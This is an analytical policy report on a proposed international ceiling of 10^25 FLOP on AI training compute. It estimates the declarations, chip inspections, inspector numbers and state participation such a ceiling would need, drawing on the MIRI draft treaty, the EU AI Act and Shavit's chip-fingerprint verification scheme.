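If developers trained many models just below a 10^25 FLOP ceiling, inspectors would need to know about those runs too. They could not distinguish a run that will stop at 9 × 10^24 FLOP from one that will continue to 2 × 10^25 until the larger run crossed the ceiling. A ban therefore needs a reporting threshold below the ceiling, which means more developers would have to declare training runs than would have to cancel or shrink one.

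The declarations also have to come before training starts. A site with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed can go from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP in less than three days, so a report filed after the run passes 10^24 might arrive too late to stop it.

### The procedure in the MIRI draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues makes states responsible for the declarations. Before anyone in its jurisdiction starts a run above 10^22 FLOP, a state must send the treaty's technical body an estimate of the run's total compute, along with all the training code and data. The body's staff may examine the data only under supervision, but they can refuse permission for the run if the state does not give them enough access.

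Two inspectors, one representing the United States and one representing China, must then approve the run in writing while on site. Either can refuse or demand changes. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. During training, the technical body can ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. If these show worrying abilities, it can pause that run or every run of the same type.

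The technical body can exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its director considers safe, unless the United States or China vetoes the exemption. Exempt projects below the ban get a presumption of approval, and some may exceed the ban. These exemptions would probably not reduce the number of declarations near 10^25 FLOP by much, because Epoch AI has found only language and video models at that scale.

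States would also have to declare hardware. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each would have to find and list every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s and move it into a declared facility.

This procedure amounts to a licensing system that starts with very small runs of 10^22 FLOP, which cost about $14,000 at 2025 rental prices. Scher and colleagues chose that level so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach it. At 40% of peak speed, they would need 18 days. A research student with a modest grant could afford such a run, but would need approval from inspectors sent by two governments.

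The United States and China could start with much lighter declarations. MIRI suggests that, before they agree on any limits, the two countries should notify each other of major training runs and periodically disclose what their most important AI systems can do. This would give them some practice with declarations before a ban depended on them.

### How many declarations a year?

No government publishes a count of training runs, so any estimate has to start from released models. Epoch AI's count of models that had passed 10^23 FLOP, or might have, rose from 167 in April 2024 to 221 that October and at least 324 in May 2025. That is an increase of roughly 160 a year. Developers announced about 24 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2024. The geometric mean of these two rates gives an estimate for 10^24:

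√(160 × 24) ≈ 60 models a year

The table below relies on three further assumptions:

- A developer who can't train a model above the ceiling trains one below it instead, and that model is still large enough to declare.
- Each release requires between one and three declared runs. The higher figure allows for abandoned runs, internal models and large trials, but it is a guess.
- The number of runs at every size grows by a factor of 1.8 between 2025 and 2027. This is the growth in Kumar and Manning's median forecast for new models above 10^25 FLOP.

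| Ceiling (FLOP) | Reporting threshold (FLOP) | Declarations a year, one per release | Three per release | Three per release, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 10^24 | 60 | 180 | 330 |
| 10^25 | 10^23 | 160 | 480 | 870 |
| 10^26 | 10^25 | 24 | 72 | 130 |
| 10^26 | 10^24 | 60 | 180 | 330 |

Under these assumptions, the number of declarations depends on the reporting threshold, not the ceiling. If reporting starts at 10^24 FLOP, a ceiling at 10^26 produces as many declarations as one at 10^25. A frontier-only cap reduces the number only if negotiators raise the reporting threshold along with the ceiling, in which case it falls by about 60%.

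By mid-2025, about two to three dozen developers had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP, and twelve had trained one above 10^25. A 10^25 ceiling with a reporting threshold of 10^24 FLOP would therefore have required declarations from at least twice as many developers as had trained models above the ceiling.

The estimate for reporting from 10^23 FLOP is the least reliable and probably too low. Epoch misses many models of that size, and the compute for one run at 10^25 FLOP is enough for 100 experiments at 10^23. At MIRI's threshold of 10^22, the same rate of increase would mean more than 400 releases a year, and the real number could be several times higher.

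The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules on large models. It has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A unit of that size could read 180 short notifications a year, or about four per person, but it could not examine the full code and data for 870 runs, which the MIRI procedure would require.

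### Europe's experience at 10^25

The EU's notification duty at 10^25 FLOP is much lighter. The European Commission expects companies to estimate a model's training compute before they begin a large pretraining run, and they must notify it within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold. In two weeks, the site with 100,000 H100s could perform nearly 5 × 10^25 operations, almost five times the threshold. That delay is acceptable in a law that lets the company continue training, but it would make a ban ineffective.

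Before the duty took effect in August 2025, the European Commission said that a handful of companies were developing such models. A spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told Out-Law that "large numbers of models" had probably passed the threshold. Both statements can be true, because large developers release several models each. However, Epoch AI lists twelve companies, which is more than a handful. Some of the twelve may not have to notify anyone, since the law covers only models placed on the EU market.

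The number of notifications received is not public, but the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* reports that the AI Office has received information from companies and discussed compliance with them since August 2025. It adds that most of the relevant companies have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

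More is known about a lighter duty, which generally starts at 10^23 FLOP and requires companies to publish a summary of the data they used to train each model. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, searched for these summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports 39 summaries and 20 models that appeared to lack one, so about a third of the expected summaries seemed to be missing. Anyone can check whether a public summary exists, but outsiders would find it much harder to catch a company that failed to send a confidential notification.

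These 59 cases are also far fewer than the at least 324 models that had passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025. One reason is that companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. A treaty that exempted existing models would start with a similarly short list.

### The dispute over Europe's threshold

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the Commission's draft and final guidelines, shows that the draft started the lighter duty at 10^22 FLOP, the same figure as MIRI's reporting threshold. The Commission raised this to 10^23 FLOP after a public consultation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Companies and governments have since pushed for a similar increase in the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

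Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Some experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, also supported a revision. By April 2026, Bertuzzi was calling the threshold outdated because it reflected technology from two and a half years earlier. The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation but had not committed to doing so. Its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

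The case for raising the threshold is strong because EU law uses it to identify the most advanced models, and a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is no longer one of them. But compute alone is a poor guide to which models are advanced, as Regnier acknowledged when he pointed out that DeepSeek had reached the frontier with less compute. He wanted the Commission to adjust the threshold over time and add measures of ability. The Commission can already classify a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if it is capable enough. Companies, however, want a rule that stays the same while they plan a model.

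One argument for a ceiling at 10^25 is that European law already uses that number, and this argument would no longer apply if the Commission moved its threshold to 10^26. Moving the threshold would not directly affect whether a model can help someone make a weapon, because a model does not become safer when other models surpass it.

### Two American attempts

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations, including any they planned for the next six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report, even if they trained nothing. The department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. That estimate was well above the number of companies that had trained a model of that size, partly because it included the cluster owners. The proposal relied on an executive order by President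 Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025 before the department issued a final rule.

California's SB 53 applies its most demanding requirement, a plan for managing catastrophic risk, only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A treaty could likewise use a revenue test to shorten the form for small developers, but not to decide who has to file. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which a start-up can raise from investors before it has sold anything. A state-backed laboratory such as Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute may have little revenue but still be able to train a large model, so a revenue test could exempt some of the developers that other governments most want to know about.

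### What counts as one run

Even with a fixed reporting threshold, the number of declarations can vary widely depending on how the form defines a run, including how it treats post-training. The European Commission treats everything a company builds from one large pretraining run as the same model, even if later versions are sold under new names. If OpenAI made o1 from GPT-4o, the two would need only one notification. Scher and colleagues treat post-training as a run of its own, so each round above 10^22 FLOP would need a new declaration. The same developers would file, but more often. They also do not specify in their definitions whether several rounds on the same model add up, so a developer could potentially split a forbidden amount of post-training into smaller rounds.

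The compute used to generate synthetic data can put a developer over a threshold. The EU counts this compute if the data are private, but the MIRI draft defines training as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, which seems to exclude data generation. Ai2's Olmo 3, for example, only just passed 10^24 FLOP. Under the MIRI definition, a slightly smaller run would have avoided a reporting threshold at that level. If developers had to count all synthetic data, the compute Ai2 used to generate it would probably have kept the project above the threshold.

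The number of filers would depend most on how the form counts the compute of reused models. If it added the original model's compute to that of the modification, anyone who fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B, even for an hour, would have to declare a model of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and there could be thousands of filers. If it counted only the new compute, almost none of them would have to file.

The EU takes a middle course, making modifiers responsible if they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. If a modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. Under this substitute rule, a modifier who used 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, the amount used for the larger Thomson model, would be responsible if the original model had no systemic risk but not if it did, which is the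 wrong way round for a treaty about dangerous abilities.

Lawyers also disagree with the Commission's summary on distillation. The summary leaves out the teacher model's compute, but according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the guidelines include the original model's compute when someone distils or compresses it. The two may be describing different cases, but a treaty would have to specify which rule applies. If MBZUAI had to add the compute of the other companies' models that generated some of K2-V2's training text, K2-V2 could move from below a 10^25 ceiling to above it.

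The EU's rules offer less guidance on abandoned runs, because they apply to models on the market. The Commission also includes internal models that are essential to a service sold in the EU or affect people's rights there. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that a company therefore can't assume a model is exempt because it was never released. The Commission does exempt models developed solely for scientific research. A treaty could not safely copy that exemption, because a research model can be as capable as a commercial one, and inspectors most need to hear about the runs that developers plan to keep secret.

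If developers declare runs in advance, the record will include runs they later abandon. Developers would still have to distinguish new runs from restarts in their declarations. Large runs crash often, as the Swiss engineers who trained Apertus found, and requiring a new declaration after each crash would make no sense. A sensible rule would treat training that resumes from a checkpoint as part of the same run and add the compute it uses to the run's total.

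### Who signs the form

A joint project could require one filing or several. For Apertus, one of the three Swiss partners could file for all of them, or each could file separately. Three universities led projects above 10^24 FLOP, but 16 would have to file if the rule covered every university with staff among the contributors to Apertus and Olmo 3. The EU puts the obligation on the organisation that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and offers it under its own name. That would usually mean one filer per project.

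The answer also depends on whether the treaty places the duty to declare on the developer, the computer's owner or a state. The table below uses counts for mid-2025, except that the known developers at 10^24 FLOP include some that passed that threshold later. Owners and host countries are counted if they have a site that could finish such a run in 90 days.

| Who files | At 10^25 FLOP | At 10^24 FLOP |
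|---|---|---|
| Lead developer | 12 companies | At least 22 developers |
| Owner of a large enough site | A little over 30 known owners | More, but no good count |
| Developer's home state | 4 states | 6 to 8 states |
| State that hosts a large enough site | 13 known countries | At least 21 countries |

If the owners of the computers file the declarations, a university that trains on a shared machine does not have to. The Swiss supercomputing centre would file for all the users of its Alps machine, and Amazon would have filed for the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon-180B. But an owner may not know what a customer is training, or whether the customer will continue the run on someone else's chips. Developers know both, but they have more reason than owners to lie in a declaration.

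The MIRI draft avoids some of this by having states file for everyone in their jurisdiction, but it doesn't specify which state is responsible when a developer in one country rents chips in another. Falcon-180B could have required a declaration from the United Arab Emirates, from the country where Amazon's chips were, or from both.

The safest arrangement is for the developer and the site's owner each to report the run to their own government, under a shared reference number. A false declaration would then require both organisations to tell the same lie, and the treaty body could avoid counting the run twice. However, owners who never train a model would also have to file. At 10^25 FLOP, these would include companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave whenever a customer used their chips for a declared run.

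## How much inspection would the ceiling require?

To find training that developers don't declare, inspectors would have to check how the world's AI chips have been used. For a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, they would need to examine about 19,000 randomly chosen chips every 90 days to have a 95% chance of catching one forbidden run. That is ten times as many as for a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, and a tenth as many as for 10^24. An inspectorate smaller than the one for nuclear material might be able to do this, but it would need tools that nobody has finished building.

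### Why inspectors would look at chips

A finished model is a file of numbers that doesn't reliably show how much compute went into it. People can copy the file without leaving a trace, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that they can run it on consumer graphics cards. Inspectors who waited for the finished model would often arrive after it had spread.

Inspectors would not learn much from testing the model either. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review the treaty proposals made since 2023 and find that most rely on compute thresholds, partly because chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. Tests of what a model can do are far less mature. Rewording a question can significantly change a model's score, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model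 as safe.

Under Shavit's proposal, each chip would keep evidence of its work. At random moments during training, about once every ten days on average, the chip's built-in software would save a copy of whatever part of the model's parameters the chip holds in memory and record a short digital fingerprint of that copy. The developer would keep a record of every training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.

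An inspector first checks a chip's serial number against a register to confirm that the owner still has the chip, then reads the fingerprints and looks for signs of tampering. For each fingerprint, the developer must produce the record of the training run it came from, and the two sides test whether that training would have produced the fingerprinted parameters. If it would, the record shows how much compute the run had used when the fingerprint was taken. Owners who don't want inspectors in their data centres could remove the storage drives and send the server to a neutral site.

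### The sampling argument

Suppose a fraction f of the world's AI chips takes part in a forbidden run. One randomly chosen chip misses the run with probability 1 − f, so s checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)^s. For a 95% chance of detection, that probability must fall to 0.05:

s = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − f) ≈ 3/f

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small f, ln(1 − f) is about −f. If one chip in 1,000 took part, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks. Finding one of these chips is enough, because its fingerprint leads to the record of the whole run.

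The answer therefore depends on how many chips exist. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis from June, gives 20.2 million for 31 March. If the total has since grown 2.6-fold a year, the recent rate Li measured, it is now close to 40 million.

A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,250 H100s, or one in 6,200 of the March total:

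s ≈ 3 ÷ (3,250 ÷ 20,200,000) ≈ 19,000

| Ceiling (FLOP) | H100s in a 90-day run | Checks with 15 million chips | Checks with 20.2 million | Checks with 40 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,500 | 1,400 | 1,900 | 3,700 |
| 10^25 | 3,250 | 14,000 | 19,000 | 37,000 |
| 10^24 | 325 | 140,000 | 190,000 | 370,000 |

Small changes to a ceiling near 10^25 FLOP also affect how much inspection it would require. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge that would prohibit all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. With the March total, enforcing that limit would take about 7,500 checks instead of 19,000.

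A developer could train more slowly on fewer chips to make each round of checks less likely to find one of those chips, but the longer run would go through more rounds. Shavit calculates that stretching a run raises the chance of escaping detection by less than 5%. Four rounds a year come to about 76,000 checks for a 10^25 FLOP ceiling.

Shavit estimates 77,200 checks a year for a run of almost this size. The agreement is partly luck, because Shavit's assumptions differ in ways that offset each other. Assuming half as many chips and aiming for 90% detection both lower the number. Assuming that chips run at peak speed raises it, because a forbidden run then needs fewer chips and is harder to find.

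The way a treaty counts arithmetic can double the number of checks inspectors need. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts an 8-bit operation as a full FLOP, so a developer using the faster 8-bit format could reach the ceiling with half as many chips. Inspectors would then need about 37,000 checks each quarter, even with the March total.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that every chip is equally likely to be sampled. But one new chip may count as two or three H100-equivalents, so a run on the newest hardware would use fewer physical chips than the table shows. Inspectors could correct for this by making a chip's chance of selection proportional to its speed.

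The calculation also assumes that a check on a participating chip always finds evidence. With one fingerprint every ten days on average, about 5% of chips would have none after 30 days of training, which adds about 5% to the number of checks. If inspectors recognised only half of the participating chips they examined, they would need twice as many checks. These calculations fail if a government keeps chips off the register or falsifies their logs, and extra sampling cannot fully make up for that.

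A fingerprint taken before a run crosses the ceiling does not prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. Shavit's scheme therefore guarantees detection only for runs that reach at least twice the limit. A reporting threshold of 10^24 FLOP would close most of this gap. Any undeclared run would break the rules once it passed 10^24 FLOP, and a run of 10^25 FLOP does 90% of its arithmetic after that point.

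Inspectors would then have to police the reporting threshold too. With 19,000 checks, they would have only about a 26% chance of catching an undeclared run of 10^24 FLOP. A developer who made five such runs would face a 78% chance of being caught at least once. That may be enough to make companies declare their runs if the penalties are serious, but this many checks would be a poor way to enforce a ban at 10^24 FLOP.

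### Visiting sites and registering chips

Inspectors could save work by skipping sites too small for the run they are looking for. By mid-2025, seven known sites were large enough to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and 55 were large enough for one of 10^25. With so few sites, visiting a random sample would save little more work. To have a 95% chance of visiting a single violating site among 55, inspectors would have to visit 53. Visiting every site quarterly would take 28 trips a year for a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP and 220 for one of 10^25. Both numbers would be higher today.

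At a large site, inspectors would still have to examine many chips. The largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy 0.3% of it, and inspectors would have to check about 1,000 chips to find that run with 95% confidence, or about 100 for a run of 10^26 FLOP. If every site is larger than the run, dividing the checks among sites in proportion to their size leaves the total unchanged. Concentrating chips at fewer sites therefore reduces travel much more than it reduces the number of chips to check.

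A register of chips would also help, because inspectors can't draw a random sample without a list, and they would never select a chip that isn't on it. Manufacturers could supply the serial numbers of new chips and report each sale. Epoch AI's estimates of the total cover only five suppliers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), and a treaty body could begin with those.

If registered chips could also report their fingerprints over a network, inspectors could review far more chips remotely. Shavit thinks such reports might deter most developers but would not be enough against a well-resourced government, so inspectors would still need to physically check a sample of chips for tampering.

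Older chips make inspection difficult. When Shavit wrote in 2023, companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and some might be impossible to upgrade or even locate. Shavit expected these chips to matter less as newer ones replaced them. The world total has since passed 20 million H100-equivalents, so a treaty would start with a much larger stock to find and register.

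### Monitoring clusters of 16 chips

The 16-chip rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues would require much more inspection than a random sample, because inspectors would monitor every cluster of more than 16 chips. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if they are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their owner has networked them to work together. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would qualify if they were in the same building, as would a single rack of Nvidia's newer GB200 system.

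The draft sets the limit there because few private individuals own that much hardware, and smaller clusters would be hard to combine over an ordinary internet connection. In the monitored facilities, inspectors would first determine whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would have continuous physical access initially, but tamper-resistant features on the chips might later let them visit less often.

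MIRI admits that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". But it argues that so few chips would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, an unprecedented length of time in which somebody might notice.

A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP could use a higher chip limit than MIRI's 16 with the same margin of safety. A cluster of 160 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10^25 FLOP on MIRI's assumptions, and would cost about $5 million. Raising the limit to 160 chips would exempt many university departments and small companies from inspection. This is the largest practical advantage of a 10^25 ceiling over MIRI's, but negotiators would lose it if they kept the 16-chip limit to enforce the low reporting threshold.

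The limit might also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues note that if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the size of cluster that inspectors must monitor also shrinks threefold a year. After three years, a limit of 160 H100s would have to drop to about six, and a limit of 16 to less than one. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

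The H100-equivalent also needs a precise definition, because Epoch AI measures it by 8-bit speed and the treaty draft by 16-bit speed. For chips that can't do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI substitutes the 16-bit figure, which gives them half the H100-equivalents they would have under the draft. A cluster of such chips that Epoch AI counts as 10 H100-equivalents would count as about 20 under the draft, enough to require monitoring.

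### Nuclear and chemical inspectors

Shavit compares the number of inspectors needed with the number at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The comparison assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end, with 90% probability, would take about 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector did 1,000 checks a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

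At the same rate, the 76,000 checks calculated above would need 76 inspectors. With 40 million chips, the number of inspectors would be about 1,500 for a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, 150 for 10^25 and 15 for 10^26. So an organisation of the IAEA's size could handle a 10^25 ceiling, while a 10^24 ceiling would need one several times larger.

The assumption that each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year is the weakest part of this estimate. An inspector would have to check four or five chips every working day and compare fingerprints with training records in that time. Shavit thinks this is plausible if owners bring the chips to a central location. If inspectors had to travel and managed only 200 checks a year each, a 10^25 ceiling would require about 760 inspectors for a stock of 40 million chips.

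IAEA inspectors make roughly 3,000 visits a year to some 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, and their programme costs around €150 million. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can inspect nearly 5,000 chemical plants. It carried out 241 industrial inspections in 2019, when its entire budget was about €70 million. At that rate, the average plant would be inspected about once every 20 years.

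Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. The IAEA spends about €500,000 a year per inspector, including equipment and analysis. At that rate, 150 chip inspectors would cost about €75 million a year. By comparison, 20 million H100s would be worth more than $600 billion at 2025 prices.

An important similarity between chips and nuclear centrifuges is that both can be used for permitted or forbidden work. As Shavit notes, the same centrifuges can make uranium for power stations or for bombs, depending on how long they run and how the operator connects them. But uranium has to pass through the plant, where inspectors can weigh it, seal it and check later whether any is missing. If a chip trained a forbidden model one day and answered customers' questions the next, inspectors could tell the difference only from its logs.

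Inspectors would also have much less time to act, since the largest sites could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP within hours. A visit every few months could reveal the violation afterwards but could not interrupt it. Inspections at the OPCW's rate could not interrupt a run either, unless chips also reported automatically between visits.

Inspections of AI chips would fall mostly on the two leading powers, whereas nuclear safeguards fall mainly on countries without nuclear weapons. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the computing capacity sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. A closer precedent may be the START treaties, under which Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles in return for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

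### Few hosts or many?

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own 71% of the world's chip capacity, which is the best argument that a 10^25 FLOP ceiling is manageable. Developers who rent chips, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would need few inspections of their own, because inspectors could check much of their training by visiting Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

Hosts also keep commercial records. A customer who trains a model at the ceiling runs up a bill of about $14 million. Inspectors could use these bills to decide which chips to examine first, and would then need fewer checks than if they chose chips purely at random.

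Large sites are hard to hide, too. The five largest by computing capacity have a combined 4.4 million H100-equivalents or so, equal to more than a fifth of the world total in March. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that Epoch had found 86 sites by September 2026, with an estimated 44% of global capacity. Inspectors could therefore cover nearly half of the world's AI computing capacity by visiting fewer than 100 sites.

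If the chips in the other 56% were in sites averaging 10,000 H100-equivalents, there would have been about 1,100 more sites in March, nearly as many as the IAEA covers. The 10,000 figure is only an illustration, but a site of that size could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a month, so inspectors could not safely leave it out.

These sites also have more varied owners. Epoch AI assigns a significant minority of chips to "Other" customers, a category that excludes the largest technology and cloud companies, the leading AI developers and China. Its figures for China leave out smuggled chips. Some large data centres are in countries with no known developer at this scale. DayOne Nusajaya, which has the fifth-largest power capacity on Epoch AI's list of data centres, is in Malaysia. Malaysia would have to admit inspectors because of what the data centre's tenants might do.

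Small training runs can be harder to find at large hosts, which do many things at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs simultaneously. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing capacity to serve customers and the rest for research and training. A 10^25 FLOP run is a minor project at such a company and would be much less conspicuous than a 10^26 FLOP run.

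On balance, the number of sites and chips to inspect would not by itself make a 10^25 FLOP ceiling unmanageable. Existing inspectorates handle a comparable number of sites, and the chip checks are feasible if the five large owners cooperate. It is much less clear that a 10^24 FLOP ceiling would be manageable, because so many unlisted organisations own the few hundred chips needed.

### Which methods are ready?

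Epoch AI already finds large data centres using satellite images and building permits. Its June analysis covered only 26% of the world's capacity as of March, but coverage had reached 44% by September, after the researchers expanded the project. Governments could do better, since they can also examine electricity use, draw on intelligence and require owners to report. Scher and colleagues would add whistleblowers and "challenge inspections", in which inspectors visit suspicious sites outside their routine.

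Physical inspection is also possible today, and Scher and colleagues expect a treaty to depend on it at first. Remote attestation, which lets a distant inspector verify what software a chip is running, was at an early stage in 2025, according to their paper. They think even a finished version would not remove the need to know where the chips are.

The fingerprint system that underlies the sampling argument is further from use. Shavit presented it as a design with unsolved problems. Software on the chip would have to recognise which part of the chip's memory held a model's parameters. It would also have to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and no straightforward method existed for doing so. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer does both. Checking a training record is also difficult, because repeating an entire run would take as much computing as the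 original and small differences between machines would prevent an exact match.

A treaty that began now would therefore have to station inspectors at large sites instead of sampling chips around the world, so its staff would depend on the number of sites. Epoch AI now tracks 96. Two inspectors at each, one for the United States and one for China, would be 192 people, before allowing for shifts or holidays. Another 1,100 smaller sites would take 2,200 more. Until chips can produce reliable evidence themselves, a 10^25 ceiling would need far more inspectors than the sampling formula implies. Under a 10^26 ceiling, inspectors could concentrate on the few dozen largest sites.

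## Would so broad a ceiling be harder to agree than a frontier-only cap?

A ceiling at 10^25 FLOP would probably be harder to agree than one at 10^26, mainly because it would demand much more of the United States and China and require inspections in more countries. The larger number of developers is only a minor reason. The weakness of a frontier-only cap is that only the United States would have to cut back, since only American companies are known to have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP.

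### More firms, more governments

When a ceiling covers one more American company, the American government has to regulate it and the company may lobby against the treaty, but the negotiators face no new government. Of the twelve companies at 10^25 FLOP, seven are American and three are Chinese, so two national regulators could handle ten of them. Each additional state, by contrast, has to ratify the treaty and pass laws to implement it, and can ask for something in return.

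A government may also object to a ceiling on behalf of companies that are still well below it. France and Germany both wanted the EU to raise its 10^25 threshold, although France had only one company above it and Germany had none.

A state can matter to a treaty because it has developers, hosts large clusters or makes chips. The chip-making states are needed whatever the ceiling, because members who can't track new chips can't know who will be able to break the ban. Scher and colleagues describe a chip supply chain concentrated in a few places. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors used in them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need, including SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea.

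| Governments needed | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a known developer | 1 | 4 | 6 to 8 |
| Those hosting a site that could finish a run in 90 days | 1 | 13 | At least 21 |
| Main chip makers besides the US and China | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All of these and China, each counted once | 5 | 17 | More than 20 |

Agreement among 17 governments would be harder to reach than among five, but the added difficulty is manageable. Seven are EU members, so negotiators could settle much of the treaty with them as a group. Taiwan is the most awkward case because China does not recognise its government. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an existing arrangement, under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

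Not all 17 countries would have to join at the start. Norway, for example, has one site that is large enough, and treaty members could refuse to sell it more chips if it stayed out. But the agreement would need the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but did nothing to stop anyone else, the next developer would need a couple of years to catch up.

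### What each country would give up

The table below shows how much smaller the largest known training run in each of six countries would have to be to comply with each ceiling.

| Country | Largest known run | Cut at 10^26 | Cut at 10^25 | Cut at 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Grok 4 (xAI) | 80% | 98% | 99.8% |
| China | GLM-4-Plus (Zhipu) | None | 72% | 97% |
| France | Mistral Large 2 | None | 52% | 95% |
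| Saudi Arabia | Aramco Metabrain AI | None | 9% | 91% |
| Switzerland | Apertus 70B | None | None | 85% |
| United Arab Emirates | K2-V2 (MBZUAI) | None | None | 84% |

These figures are cuts in compute, and the loss of ability would be smaller. They leave out larger models that developers would have trained later, and Chinese companies may have undisclosed runs bigger than Zhipu's.

The narrow scope of a frontier-only cap does not make it easy to agree. A cap at 10^26 FLOP would require an American president to stop the country's leading companies from training larger models while Chinese companies caught up. Zhipu could nearly triple the size of its largest known run before reaching the cap. China would give up only runs its companies might carry out in future. An American negotiator would find that a poor bargain unless China offered something else.

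At 10^25 both countries would have to make large cuts. The United States would still lose more, because it has far more chips and a common ceiling would reduce that advantage in training. American companies could keep using the chips to serve customers.

The leading companies would also keep their existing models under the draft by Scher and colleagues. xAI could keep selling Grok 4, while a 10^25 ceiling would limit a newcomer to a fiftieth of Grok 4's training compute. The agreement would therefore protect incumbents from some competition, and they could stop paying for ever larger runs. Investors who financed data centres for much bigger models would lose out, and Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

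Better algorithms could reduce the incumbents' advantage by eventually letting a newcomer match Grok 4 with a run of 10^25 FLOP. The MIRI draft bans the research that would produce them, so the companies that were ahead when the treaty began would tend to stay ahead. Newcomers could still download the best open-weight models and adapt them within the limit on post-training.

Companies planning their first very large model would lose the most relative to what they already have. Universities and national programmes would lose little at first. The Swiss team behind Apertus, for example, could train a successor with about one and a half times as much compute and stay under 10^25 FLOP, whereas a 10^24 ceiling would prevent it from even repeating the original run.

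### The charge of unfairness

A government without a leading developer could complain that the countries that moved first would keep their models and forbid everyone else to build equally capable ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 faced the same complaint. It recognises only the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers. The other members promise not to build nuclear weapons, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment by the five to negotiate on disarmament.

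The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty now has 191 parties, so an unequal bargain can attract nearly every state. But India, which called the treaty discriminatory, never joined, and neither did Pakistan or Israel. North Korea joined and then left. All four built nuclear weapons. A compute treaty could likewise attract many states with no plans to train a large model, without the few that have such plans.

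Defenders of a low ceiling can reply that, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it sets one rule for everybody, so the United States would be under the same limit as Switzerland. A rule that applied only to named leaders would leave other developers free to train the models the leaders had to give up. If the aim is to keep new models from helping people make weapons, a model's country of origin doesn't matter.

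This reply is strong for future training but weaker if existing models stay in use. Miotti's draft is more consistent because it also bans possessing, transferring or using any system above its ceiling, for military as well as civilian purposes. If its ceiling were set at 10^25 FLOP, the leaders would have to withdraw at least the 33 models counted by mid-2025.

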